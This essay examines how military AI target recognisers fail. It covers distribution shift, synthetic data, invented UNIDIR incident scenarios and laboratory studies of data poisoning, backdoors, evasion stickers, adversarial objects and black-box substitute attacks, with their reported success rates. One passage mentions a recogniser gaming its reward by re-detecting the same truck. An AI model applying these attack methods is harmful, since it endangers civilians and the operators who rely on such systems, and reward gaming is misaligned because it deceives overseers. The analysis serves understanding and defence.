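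Sending a second drone to check whether a building is occupied may help less than a commander expects. Suppose each drone wrongly reports "clear" for 10 per cent of occupied buildings. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time. But if both rely on the same spoofed navigation signal, they may inspect the same wrong building, and the chance that both are wrong stays close to 10 per cent. A commander who sees two matching reports may then think the risk is a tenth of what it is.

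### Who answers for a failure that nobody foresaw

Soldiers can guard against an error that testing has revealed. Popular Science gives the example of a camera that mistakes trees for civilians. An infrared sensor might also mistake the heat of several clustered radiators for people, and if no test included radiators, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the attack. Spazian and colleagues, again drawing on *Known Unknowns*, write that testing cannot necessarily validate a complex system against every issue it might meet. Some undetected errors like this, the "known unknowns" of the title, will therefore remain in any such system that an army uses.

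This creates a paradox about responsibility. We usually blame people for harm only if they could have foreseen it. Nobody foresaw the radiators, so it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths that followed. Yet everybody knew that autonomous systems fail, and Spazian and colleagues suggest that this knowledge may be a basis for anticipating harm. Requiring specific foresight would leave nobody answerable for a whole class of deaths, but accepting general foresight would make anyone who uses such a weapon answerable for every accident, including those they took great care to prevent. Speaking to Popular Science, Holland Michel asked how the law can make anyone accountable for a failure point that nobody could have found with existing tests.

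The paradox is less severe for institutions than for individuals. If one use in a thousand ends in a serious mistake that nobody predicted, an operator who launches the weapon once can reasonably expect nothing to go wrong. But a defence ministry that plans 5,000 uses should expect about five such mistakes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The ministry should prepare for these mistakes even though it doesn't know where they will happen, just as a bus company is expected to prepare for crashes without knowing where the next one will be.

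It seems fair, then, to place more of the responsibility on whoever approved the weapon for wide use. Spazian and colleagues report a similar finding from earlier UNIDIR work, that responsibility for preventing unintended consequences does not necessarily rest with a single actor. Kostopoulos warns, however, of "distributed responsibility", in which so many people share the responsibility that nobody can be held to account. Moving responsibility up to the ministry helps only if a particular official had to accept the one-in-a-thousand figure and sign for it.

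This doesn't settle criminal guilt, for which courts generally look for intent or knowledge about the attack in question. It is more directly relevant to compensation and to the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander can include a known failure rate in that judgement, but this is much harder if nobody can estimate the rate.

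### Whether autonomous systems fail in a unique way

In the study's press release (UNIDIR, 2021), Holland Michel acknowledges that all complex weapons fail, but calls autonomous systems "unique" because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

Data failures in autonomous systems can't be unique for being inevitable if all complex weapons fail, and they aren't unique for being unforeseeable either. The American Mark 14 torpedo of the Second World War had no learned model and didn't choose targets, but it ran deeper than its crews set it to run, its magnetic exploder often went off early, and its contact exploder tended to fail on a square hit. The navy needed nearly two years of war to identify and correct these faults, so submariners who fired the torpedo in 1942 knew it might fail but couldn't predict how.

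Width is a better candidate. Twenty things that may or may not be present in a scene, such as fog, dust, netting or a low sun, can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million. Testing one combination a minute would take about two years without a break. A torpedo also meets endless combinations of conditions, but most make no difference to it, whereas any visible detail could in principle change an image classifier's output. This is still a difference of degree, and it doesn't hold for every autonomous system. A weapon that attacks any radar on a listed frequency ignores nearly everything in its surroundings and has fewer ways to go wrong than many crewed weapons.

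A more practical objection is that engineers can estimate how many failures there will be without foreseeing each one, as insurers do with house fires. If testers try a weapon in a fair sample of the conditions it will be used in, the failure rate they measure will include failures that nobody predicted.

The difficulty is in getting a fair sample. Let r be the failure rate in tested conditions, u the share of uses that fall outside those conditions, and s the failure rate there. The overall rate is:

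(1 − u) × r + u × s

Suppose r is 2 per cent and u is 10 per cent. Nobody has measured s, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the overall rate lies between 1.8 and 11.8 per cent. More trials of the same kind will measure r more precisely but won't narrow this range. An enemy can also raise u on purpose by seeking out conditions that the testers left out.

One case suggests that s can be very high. The technology news site Fudzilla reported US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental target recogniser. The system first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the system was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time. His figure is a rough recollection with no published trial behind it, but the account fits the Army Research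 Laboratory's finding about camera angles.

An average failure rate can also hide the risk that identical drones will fail together. If 100 drones each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 100 run the same model, and the weather makes that model fail one day in a hundred, the average is still 1 per cent, but all 100 fail on the same day. This problem isn't unique to autonomous systems, since a design fault shared by every Mark 14 torpedo had a similar effect.

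"Unique" is therefore too strong. But systems that interpret their surroundings with a learned model do seem to have more ways to fail than most weapons, and their measured failure rates seem less likely to hold in new conditions. This is enough to support Holland Michel's argument about responsibility.

### What synthetic data can repair

If testing and training leave out too many conditions, engineers can try to create the missing examples. Deng introduces diplomats to synthetic data, which is generated on a computer instead of collected from the world. Engineers usually try to reproduce the statistical properties of a real dataset, but they can also exaggerate certain features or simulate events for which they have no records.

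Armed forces often have plenty of data but lack usable training examples. Deng cites a 2020 survey of US Defense Department personnel in which only 13 per cent of those on active duty said their agency had systems to label data effectively, and 65 per cent said fighters spend more time looking for the right data than using them. He finds similar complaints in Australian, British and Canadian strategy papers. Some of these problems are organisational, as he acknowledges, and better simulation won't solve them if a department refuses to share its data.

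He describes three broad ways to generate the data. With rules-based methods, people define the structure the data must have. Agent-based models simulate interactions between people or objects. Deep-learning methods learn the patterns in existing data and produce new examples. One deep-learning method, the generative adversarial network, trains two models against each other. The first generates fake pictures, and the second classifies pictures as real or fake. The first improves with this feedback until the second can no longer distinguish the fakes from real pictures.

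Simulated examples come with correct labels because engineers choose what the program draws. They can show the same tank from every angle and in every light, which addresses the mismatch between images from high-flying and low-flying drones. Simulation can also cover rare events. Deng's example is a system that looks for people stranded on their roofs by a flood, a scene for which few real pictures exist.

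Synthetic data can fill gaps as well. Deng cites work by Kannan on air-quality readings that were incomplete because a sensor had failed. A model trained on a synthetic version of the dataset made better predictions than one trained on the original, possibly because the synthetic version filled in the missing readings. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to military settings, where adversaries try to hide from sensors.

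Engineers can also use synthetic examples to balance a dataset that contains too few of one class. A technique called SMOTE takes two similar examples, a and b, and creates a new one between them:

x_new = x_a + λ(x_b − x_a), with λ between 0 and 1

Interpolating between two tanks with heat readings of 78 and 84, with λ at 0.5, produces a third with a reading of 81. It can never produce a reading of 58 from this pair, which is the reading of a tank under wet netting. To include that case, someone has to think of the netting first and then simulate it. Synthetic data are good for covering conditions that engineers know about but can't easily photograph, and much weaker against unknown ones.

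### What errors synthetic data can introduce

The most prominent risk Deng describes is the "reality gap", the subtle differences between simulated data and the real world. Machine learning models often exploit these differences and so learn things that are true only in the simulation.

Suppose engineers train the heat recogniser on real trucks, which average 40, and simulated tanks. Real tanks average 80, but the simulation makes their engines slightly too hot, so the simulated tanks average 90. The training algorithm therefore sets the boundary at 65 instead of 60, and a real tank that reads 63 is classified as a truck. An attacker could have produced much the same result by poisoning the data, but here everyone acted in good faith. If the engineers then test the recogniser on more simulated tanks, it will do very well, because the test data contain the same error as the training data.

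Engineers who simulate military targets have particular trouble avoiding this. *Autonomous Target Acquisition ATA Tech Showcase* (2023), a set of slides from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), covers using computer models to predict how targets will look in infrared and radar images. It lists difficulties including the accuracy of those models, the properties of the target's materials and targets that are unavailable. An air force has much less access to an enemy's newest vehicle, which it most needs to simulate, than to its own tanks.

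Deng writes that nearly every system has an optimal amount of synthetic data, which depends on the mix of real and synthetic examples. Beyond that amount, the model may overfit, performing well on its training data but worse on anything new. Synthetic data can also amplify a bias in the real data it is based on. Even if a dataset never mentions gender or race, features such as uniforms or signs of a weapon can carry assumptions about who is a fighter.

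Deng considers synthetic data less prone to poisoning than real data, which often come from distant or uncontrolled places. This is plausible for any single record, but an intruder who altered a widely used simulator could corrupt every dataset it produced. Deng also says that synthetic data may widen the scope for most of the risks he lists. He reports a suggestion that people tend to trust synthetic data less than real data and may therefore check them more carefully.

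His overall judgement is harder to accept. He describes military use of synthetic data as mostly experimental, but concludes that the technology is mature enough for adoption across industries and public services, including those concerned with international security. Most of the successes he cites are civilian, and success in a task such as planning bus routes is poor evidence that synthetic data will help a system recognise a camouflaged vehicle. Engineers have to compare simulated tanks with real ones in the conditions where the weapon will operate to learn whether the simulations are good enough, and they usually simulate tanks because they lack such data.

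## The 2023 risk taxonomy and its invented scenarios

*AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), a report for UNIDIR, illustrates its taxonomy of risks with a few short invented incident scenarios, because the worst accidents Puscas wanted to discuss had not happened. The report was the first stage of a project on confidence-building measures, which are steps that states take to reduce mistrust between them. Puscas wanted diplomats to share a vocabulary before they discussed remedies.

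### How Puscas built the taxonomy

Puscas read the technical and policy literature and interviewed seven experts, one of them anonymously. She ran no experiments and collected no incident data. Four outside reviewers examined the report. Much of her account of attacks on AI comes from publications by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Two of her interviewees, Andrew Lohn and Helen Toner, wrote several of these publications, so where an interview and a publication agree, both may reflect the same person's opinion.

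Puscas based the general structure of the taxonomy on a study of security risks to commercial space missions. She also describes several alternatives. The RAND Corporation had divided the risks of military AI into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic. Two British research centres had sorted AI risks by the stage at which they arise, from design through training and testing to long-term use. Sorting by stage would have separated poisoning, which happens in training, from evasion, which happens in use. Her taxonomy groups them together, which causes some problems later.

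She cites a common American definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Her own working definition focuses on consequences, namely that AI may make armed conflict more likely, set off accidents or escalation, or worsen relations between states. She assigns no probabilities and doesn't rank the categories, leaving states to set their own priorities.

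### The categories

Puscas divides the risks into those of the technology itself (safety, cybersecurity and human-machine interaction) and those to global security (miscalculation, escalation and proliferation).

Safety risks are unintended failures. They include what Puscas calls brittleness, which covers distribution shift. A brittle model can work very well under certain conditions but fail when they change. In her example, a program trained on thousands of pictures of ships still misses one when the weather changes. Safety risks also include mistakes in specifying a task. A recogniser rewarded for each military truck it detects might circle a small area and keep detecting the same truck.

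Cybersecurity risks are deliberate attacks, which Puscas sorts with a scheme long familiar in computer security:

- **Confidentiality.** The attacker extracts secrets. Someone who can feed a model enough inputs and record its outputs may be able to build a close copy of it, or find out whether a particular picture was in its training data.
- **Integrity.** The attacker makes the outputs wrong. Puscas puts both poisoning and evasion here.
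- **Availability.** The attacker slows a system down or stops it. In a "sponge attack", specially made inputs force a neural network to use far more energy and computing time than usual, which could be disastrous for a drone that has to react quickly.

One kind of attack can make another easier. An enemy with a stolen copy of a recogniser could test paint schemes on its own computers until one fooled it, then use that scheme on its tanks.

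Human-machine interaction covers automation bias, badly calibrated trust, and poor displays and training. In the second cluster, miscalculation means acting on a wrong picture of an adversary or battlefield, which an AI system might have produced from biased data. Escalation covers nuclear risks and disinformation, and proliferation covers the spread of weapons and AI software.

Puscas acknowledges that the boundaries between risk categories are not always clear. For example, she discusses the corruption of data used by military systems under two different categories. She counts an enemy's changes to a drone's training pictures as an attack on integrity. But when an enemy floods the internet with fake reports that military intelligence software then collects, she discusses it under disinformation, as a risk of escalation, so an official who read only the cybersecurity chapter would miss it.

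### The drone that strays over a border

The first scenario illustrates brittleness. A state sends a surveillance drone to watch movements along a contested border. The drone uses camera-based guidance to supplement satellite navigation, in case of spoofing or jamming. Its navigation algorithm was trained on a mixture of its own footage and simulated flights. The computer vision system fails over a landscape cluttered with mountains, lakes and settlements, and the drone flies into the neighbouring country's airspace at a time of high tension. The neighbour might mistake this for an attack and immediately respond with force.

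The scenario fits the safety category because nobody attacked the drone. Distribution shift is less clearly the cause, because Puscas doesn't say how the landscape differed from the training footage. The simulated lakes may have looked unlike real ones. But if the model had been trained on this valley and the drone still got lost, the model was too weak for the task, and more footage of the same kind might not help.

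The scenario also depends on a second failure, because satellite navigation would normally show that the drone had crossed the border. Puscas doesn't specify whether the satellite signal was missing or false, or whether the software gave priority to the camera. If the signal was missing or false, an enemy may have been partly responsible after all.

The camera guidance was itself a safeguard against spoofing, but it made the drone more exposed to distribution shift. Suppose the satellite receiver puts the drone two kilometres inside the neighbour's territory, while the camera system puts it one kilometre short of the border. If someone is spoofing the signal, the software should use the camera's position. If the landscape has caused an error in the camera system, the software should use the satellite position. The two positions alone cannot show which has happened. A cautious designer could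 make the drone turn back whenever either position is across the border. This might well have prevented the incident, but it would also make the drone easier to spoof, because an enemy with a cheap transmitter could send it home at any time.

The neighbour's air defence officers see an aircraft crossing the border and cannot tell whether its camera failed, a third party misled it, or its owner sent it. The distinction between safety and cybersecurity depends on intent, which the officers don't know when they have to decide whether to shoot.

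### Changed labels and painted buses

In the second scenario, an armed drone is sent to find and attack a group of military vehicles carrying soldiers and weapons. Puscas gives two versions, (a) and (b).

In scenario (a), a third party gains access to the classification model and subtly changes the categories labelled "enemy" and "non-enemy" in the dataset. The drone then classifies civilian buses as military vehicles and alerts its remote operators. Because the operation is moving fast and the system reports high confidence, the operators approve the strikes, which hit the buses.

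In (b), the attacker cannot break into the system, so he paints military insignia on civilian buses and various markings on the real targets. The drone identifies the buses as military and doesn't detect the real targets. This time the operators realise what has happened, hold their fire and switch off the target recognition software.

Puscas's description of (a) conflicts with her footnote. In the text, the attacker changes labelled categories in a dataset. Elsewhere she gives changing a class's labels during training as an example of poisoning, and GCSP (2022), a publication of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, likewise puts training data with incorrect labels under poisoning. In the footnote, however, she calls (a) a "white box" attack, meaning that the attacker knows the model's inner workings, and says it is premised on "a digital alteration of the inputs to the system". Altering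 the inputs of a finished model is a different attack, called evasion.

If the attacker changed training labels, the change has no effect until someone trains a model on them. The developer and its data suppliers are then best placed to prevent the failure, but they must do so before the drone enters service. They could limit who can edit labels, log every change, or ask a second team to relabel a random sample. If the attacker has switched 2 per cent of the labels, a sample of 150 pictures has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. If he has switched only 0.1 per cent, the same sample would miss them all about 86 per cent of the time, and the team would have to check roughly 3,000 pictures to get back to 95 per cent. Finding a wrong label wouldn't prove sabotage, since honest labellers also make mistakes.

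If the footnote is right, the training data are clean and the attacker alters images on their way from the camera to the model. Checking labels would not help, and the armed force would have to protect the drone's computer and data links. For example, the camera could add a cryptographic signature to each image so that the software can reject any altered image.

Puscas also writes that the attacker gained access to the model, so a third possibility is that the attacker edited the installed program to make its output for "bus" count as "enemy". This would be ordinary software tampering, and a maintenance crew could detect it by comparing the program with a trusted copy. A defence ministry would need to know which of these attacks it faced before deciding whether to spend money on its data suppliers, communications or maintenance checks.

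The painted buses in (b) fit poorly with Puscas's definition of evasion attacks as changes so subtle that the altered input looks unmodified to a person. Military insignia on a bus are meant to be conspicuous and could fool a human observer too, so they are closer to an inflatable tank than to the tiny pixel changes of a laboratory attack. The odd markings on the real targets come nearer to evasion, because a person would probably still recognise a military truck underneath them. In ordinary military language both tricks are spoofing, since they feed a system false appearances, but Puscas uses "spoofing" for false navigation signals and lists the painted vehicles as an "adversarial attack".

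Rules about access to data won't stop someone from disguising an object with paint, so testers have to try likely disguises before the drone enters service. Designers can add a sensor that paint doesn't affect, and commanders can give operators time to look at the image.

Operators with enough time might have prevented the deaths in (a) too. The buses in (a) carry no false insignia, so a person should have been able to recognise them more easily than the painted buses in (b). Civilians die in (a) but survive in (b) mainly because Puscas gave the operators in (a) a faster operation and a persuasive confidence score. The two versions therefore don't show that changed labels are more dangerous than paint.

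The attacker in (b) still gets most of what he wants. The real targets escape, and the drone's owners lose the use of their software, so an attack on integrity results in a loss of availability. Puscas adds that the operators will trust the system less and need more time to find the legitimate target.

She also notes that the law of war permits ruses unless they break another rule, and says the tactic in (a) would violate the principle of distinction between civilians and military targets. Painting insignia on civilian buses also invites an attack on civilians, so the same objection seems to apply, although she doesn't raise it there.

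### The same problems under different names

Kostopoulos extends the term "data poisoning" to an experiment in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign and a neural network no longer recognised it. Puscas drew on the same experiment for her scenario about painted vehicles.

| Report | Poisoning | Spoofing and evasion | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostopoulos, 2019 | "Data poisoning", an attack on data that includes tampering with training data and labels | Stickers on a sign count as data poisoning; "spoofing" means creating meaningless noise, under denial of data | Not named |
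| Holland Michel, 2021 | No heading of its own among the four data issues | False data | A mismatch between development data and data in use |
| Puscas, 2023 | An integrity attack, under cybersecurity | Evasion is an integrity attack, under cybersecurity; "spoofing" refers to navigation signals | "Distributional shift", under safety |

The categories differ partly because Kostopoulos looked for places where an enemy could interfere, Holland Michel looked for data faults of any cause, and Puscas looked for a way to separate accidents from attacks.

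An accident investigator would find Holland Michel's four data issues the easiest categories to apply at first. She could compare the data from a failed mission with the training data and record a mismatch without knowing whether an enemy caused it. To use Puscas's categories, she would have to establish intent, which could take months or prove impossible. But Holland Michel's categories would help her less if the mission data were normal and someone had tampered with the training data years earlier.

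These differences could also make a contract ambiguous. If a defence ministry required its supplier to protect a recogniser against "data poisoning", the supplier would have to protect it against stickers and paint if the term were used in Kostopoulos's sense. In Puscas's sense, securing the training data could be enough to meet the requirement, even if a painted truck could still fool the recogniser.

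Some of Puscas's definitions are also loose. She writes that a car under an evasion attack "would learn" to interpret an altered stop sign as a yield sign, but evasion works even on a model whose parameters never change. She defines poisoning as an attack that makes a model less accurate. A tester who took this literally could miss a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor can remain accurate on ordinary inputs. Puscas does discuss backdoors, but as the work of a malicious contractor who trains a model for someone else.

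### Whether attack is easier than defence

Puscas argues that attackers have the advantage over defenders in machine learning, as they do in ordinary computer security. Attacking a system generally takes less expertise than designing one. In one study she cites, researchers built several versions of an evasion attack in an afternoon, each with fewer than 20 lines of code. Many attack tools are also free to download. If a hundred drones run the same code, an attacker who can seize control of one may also be able to seize them all.

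Defenders can't always repair a model as they would other software. An engineer can often fix a conventional program by changing the faulty lines and checking that everything else still works. A trained model's weakness may instead come from millions of numbers that it learned together, so the developer usually has to retrain it, which can change its behaviour elsewhere. A common defence against evasion, called adversarial training, adds altered examples to the training data with their correct labels. The model then resists that kind of alteration better but may perform worse against other attacks or on ordinary inputs, a problem Puscas describes with the borrowed phrase "whack-a-mole".

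The heat-based recogniser shows the same problem on a small scale. The engineers could lower its boundary from 60 to 55 to catch the tank under wet netting, which reads 58. But on a hot day the recogniser would mislabel half the trucks instead of a quarter. The tank crew could then add more netting to bring the tank's reading down to 53.

Puscas concludes that some vulnerabilities in machine learning are "insurmountable". This is true of the heat recogniser, since a tank and a truck that both read 58 give it the same input. Retraining cannot separate them, though a second sensor might. If engineers cannot remove a weakness from a model, they may still be able to guard against it in the weapon as a whole, or avoid it by limiting where the weapon operates.

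The case for the attacker's advantage is also incomplete. We can't infer much about the cost of attacking a real drone from twenty lines of code. The attacker first has to learn enough about the model, and then has to get paint onto vehicles or false data into a guarded collection. Puscas concedes that many attacks are difficult and slow, that poisoning can require access to a great deal of data, and that defences raise the attacker's costs. A fair comparison would set the cost of one successful attack in the field against the cost of preventing it, but she gives no figures for either.

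Her table of defences lists three techniques: federated learning, which trains a model across many separate data holders; differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single record; and secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without revealing their data to one another. All three mainly protect the confidentiality of data, and none would be an obvious choice against the two attacks in her scenario, changed labels and painted buses. Her report offers better suggestions for these elsewhere, in adversarial training and an interviewee's call for better monitoring and detection of anomalies.

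### Whether the vulnerabilities are new

Puscas writes that some security risks in AI systems are new because they come from the nature of AI models, not from faults in particular products. Holland Michel went further in 2021, calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "unique". Kunertova (2026) takes the opposite view in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. She argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks. She thinks the consequences do change, because once an alliance relies on AI to see and decide, interference with its data or models can impair its ability to act under pressure.

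The Atlantic Council carried out the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Like Puscas's work, the study uses open sources, expert interviews and invented future scenarios, but it also draws on a closed workshop in Washington. Kunertova's list of possible attacks is similar to Puscas's and includes stealing a model's parameters, poisoning training data, blinding or spoofing sensors, cutting data links and destroying hardware. Puscas and Kunertova largely agree about what an enemy could do, and neither has field data that the other lacks. They disagree about whether these attacks differ in kind from older ones.

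Kunertova has a good case on poisoning. An intruder who changes labels on a contractor's server has probably stolen a password or exploited a flaw in ordinary software, and security staff already know how to make both harder. ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI* describes a white paper that calls poisoning a novel kind of attack but also warns that AI applications may be running on insecure platforms, which is a much older problem.

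Evasion is harder to fit into Kunertova's argument. Someone can paint a truck so that the recogniser mislabels it, without entering a network and without any fault in the recogniser's code. A firewall won't stop the attack, and there may be no software patch to install. Kunertova could rightly reply that armies have always disguised vehicles, but that makes evasion an old form of military deception, and her comparison is with cyber risks.

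In one of Kunertova's imagined futures, "guarded opportunism", AI's problems remain manageable with disciplined "cyber hygiene" and a resilient power supply. Cyber hygiene would help against the changed labels, but it would do very little about painted buses or camera-based navigation that fails among lakes and mountains. If a government concluded that military AI involved nothing new and gave the whole problem to its cyber command, it could easily leave nobody responsible for those two failures.

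Kunertova's emphasis on consequences still draws attention to a problem that a classification of attacks can miss. She warns that complex AI systems are prone to accidents, which makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from a system failure. The border drone's owner, for example, might sincerely but wrongly blame a technical fault.

### What an invented incident can show

A scenario can show that a series of events is possible. Puscas built hers with some care, using techniques from published research, such as camera-based drone navigation. Scenarios also help find gaps. The border drone scenario, for example, shows that someone has to decide which position the software should use when two sources disagree, and a government can raise that question with its engineers now.

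A scenario cannot show how likely those events are. The border incident ends in violence only if the camera guidance fails near the border, satellite navigation does not correct the error, and the neighbour detects the drone, takes it for an attack and responds with force. If each of these five steps has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 3 per cent. That falls to one in 100,000 if each has a 10 per cent chance, and the scenario gives no basis for judging which figure is closer.

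Vivid stories can still affect how likely people think something is. Kostopoulos warns of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging likelihood by whatever comes easily to mind. He gives the example of an analyst who interprets a military escalation in light of a recent briefing. A diplomat who has just read about strikes on civilian buses may make the same mistake.

Puscas acknowledges this limitation, writing that some of the worst cases remain "to a certain extent in the ambit of speculation" and that this calls for caution in discussing escalation. She also reports that accidental wars have been relatively rare, because leaders in a crisis have more often than not looked for a way out. She worries that AI systems might respond automatically, without that restraint. In the border scenario, this concern applies only if the neighbour's air defences are also automated. If an officer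 makes the decision, history gives some reason to expect restraint.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI makes the last step more likely. Puscas cites research suggesting that people regard some technologies as more escalatory than others even when the effects are similar. Kunertova expects the damage on the ground to matter, not whether the system that caused it used AI. Participants in her workshop considered an imaginary mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region, and they preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to other responses. This slightly supports an expectation of restraint, but experts might choose differently in a real attack.

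Civilian regulators have better evidence on some of these questions. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, uses crash reports that American law requires from companies operating autonomous vehicles on public roads. An earlier analysis of San Francisco crashes found four types: missed detections, possible false detections, planning mistakes and unexpected actions by others. Because these crashes happened, analysts can count how many belong to each type, which is impossible with invented incidents. To calculate crash rates, they also need to know how far the cars drove.

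An air force could collect comparable figures for the early steps of the border scenario by flying the drone over similar terrain, well away from any border. It could record how often the camera's position estimate was wrong by more than a kilometre and how often satellite navigation corrected the error. A trial would not show how a frightened neighbouring country would respond.

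## Laboratory experiments on poisoning, spoofing and shift

Computer scientists have tested small versions of the attacks in Puscas's scenarios. They have put stickers on road signs, hidden backdoors in networks and laid computed patterns over pictures of aircraft, then counted how often a model gave the wrong answer. UNIDIR ran none of these experiments, but its claims about poisoned and falsified data depend on research of this sort. Most of the experiments date from 2016 to 2020, so their success rates don't show how likely an attack is to fool a recogniser that an army might buy today.

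### Stickers on a stop sign

Kostopoulos and Puscas both drew on an experiment with altered stop signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether an evasion attack would work outside a computer, where distance, angle and light vary. They built two small classifiers. One sorted American road signs into 17 types and was right on 91 per cent of its test pictures. The other used a German collection, with American stop signs swapped in, and was right on 95.7 per cent. The researchers used their full knowledge of both models to compute patterns that would change the output from "stop" to a speed limit.

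They photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. Stickers in an abstract black and white design made the American-sign classifier output "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions, and stickers that looked like graffiti worked from 10. The abstract design worked from 12 positions against the German-sign classifier. The team then filmed signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour. The American-sign classifier gave the false speed limit in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames with the abstract stickers on the sign, and the German-sign classifier in 87.5 per cent.

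Fifteen successes out of 15 is weaker evidence than "100 per cent" suggests. Even if the positions had been a random sample, an attack that worked 82 per cent of the time would succeed at all 15 about once in 20 such experiments. Some of the successes were also narrow. From one position, the classifier scored "Speed Limit 45" at 0.37 and "stop" at 0.31. Four of the five failures with graffiti stickers were at 5 feet, the shortest distance, so a weapon might also identify a disguised target more reliably as it got nearer.

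The more serious limitation is that a person cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame. When the researchers cropped more or less at random, the rate at which the stickers produced the intended speed limit fell to 70 per cent for one classifier and 60 per cent for the other. A car or a drone has nobody to crop its pictures, so it needs a detector, a program that finds and names objects in a wide scene. In October 2017 a reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, reported that the signs did not fool ordinary detectors. By December Eykholt and colleagues had written up an improved attack that they said worked on a detector.

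*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts this dispute and warns that what works on digital images often fails on physical objects. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the object, so the attacker doesn't have to alter every sign. This seems a poor trade-off against a military drone, because the enemy would have to reach the aircraft to attach the sticker.

### A strip of tape and a labelled apple

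Two other examples that Holland Michel used in 2021 needed no computed pattern. In one, from 2020, the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph sign with a strip of black tape, and the cameras in two older Teslas read it as 85. The cameras were commercial products, and McAfee did this without access to their inner workings. The camera's maker replied that a person might misread the sign too. In a few tests, a newer version of the camera seemed to resist the trick.

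The apple example comes from OpenAI's 2021 work on CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with captions. Researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod. Both tests were physical, and each demonstrated a single trick, so neither gives a success rate that applies to other objects.

The apple example is still informative about newer models. CLIP recognised familiar things in sketches and unusual photographs much better than earlier networks did, which made it more robust to distribution shift. But its training had also taught it to connect written words with objects, and this gave attackers a new way to fool it. If engineers built a target recogniser on a similar model, a word painted on a lorry might affect the result as much as the lorry's shape. Testers would miss this weakness if they tried only older kinds of disguise.

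### The turtle that a network called a rifle

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) made solid objects that fooled a network from many sides, whereas stickers on a flat sign only have to work from the front. They had full access to the network, Inception-v3, which was public and correctly classified 78 per cent of pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Earlier altered images had often stopped fooling networks when the camera moved, so the researchers looked for surface patterns that worked on average across many simulated views, allowing for lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours.

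They printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each:

| Object | Intended wrong label | Given the intended label | Given another wrong label | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly, so the patterns nearly always caused a misclassification. They produced the attacker's chosen label less reliably, and the baseball got that label in only 59 photographs. An enemy who wants to hide a tank may be content with any wrong label, but one who wants a civilian bus to be classified as a tank needs that specific label.

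The researchers picked the labels "rifle" and "espresso" at random, so the turtle result doesn't show that networks are especially prone to misclassifying objects as guns. Two objects also give little indication of how often such an attack would succeed on a third. The simulations are more useful for that, because they covered 200 combinations of ten objects and randomly chosen labels. On average the simulated objects got the intended label from 83.4 per cent of viewpoints, but the rate varied a good deal, and a few combinations did far worse than the rest. The pattern also has to become stronger as the range of views grows. A turtle on a table is about the easiest case, and a vehicle that drones might photograph from any height, in any weather, with mud on it, would need a more obvious pattern, if one could be found.

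### A model seen only through its answers

In both of those experiments the attackers could inspect the network they were attacking, which an enemy usually can't do. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) asked how much an attacker could do by submitting inputs and reading the labels that came back.

The researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on them and kept its workings hidden. The network was right on about 95 per cent of ordinary digits. Starting from 150 digits of their own, the researchers submitted pictures to MetaMind and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. They then altered digits until the substitute misread them and sent the altered digits to MetaMind, whose network misread 84.24 per cent of them. They report misreading rates of 96.19 per cent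 for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94 per cent for one hosted by Google.

The attack worked even when the substitute was inaccurate. In another version, the team started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and built up to 6,400 labelled pictures. The substitute trained on these classified only 67 per cent of test digits correctly, yet the digits that fooled it also fooled MetaMind's network 78.72 per cent of the time. Networks trained on the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, so inputs that fool one tend to fool the other.

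The alterations were noticeable, though. The MetaMind results used pixel changes of 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so a person could still read the digit but would see that something was wrong with the picture. Changes of 0.25 worked 22 per cent of the time against a digit network that the researchers trained themselves, and changes of 0.5 worked 85 per cent of the time. The success rate against a network for German road signs was between 64 and 69 per cent.

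All of this was digital, and reading handwritten digits is about as far from a military task as any described here. The experiment is relevant to weapons mainly because of the access it assumes. Nobody can stage 6,400 scenes in front of an enemy drone and learn how it labelled each one, but someone who captured the drone or bought the export version could feed its recogniser as many pictures as they liked. A state that sells a weapon widely should probably assume that its enemies will be able to do this.

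### Patches over aircraft

Of these tests, the closest to a military task is in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020). Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, who worked at the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and three universities, wanted to hide parked aircraft from software that scans drone footage. A patch that misleads the detector might cover very little of a plane, whereas a camouflage net has to cover most of it.

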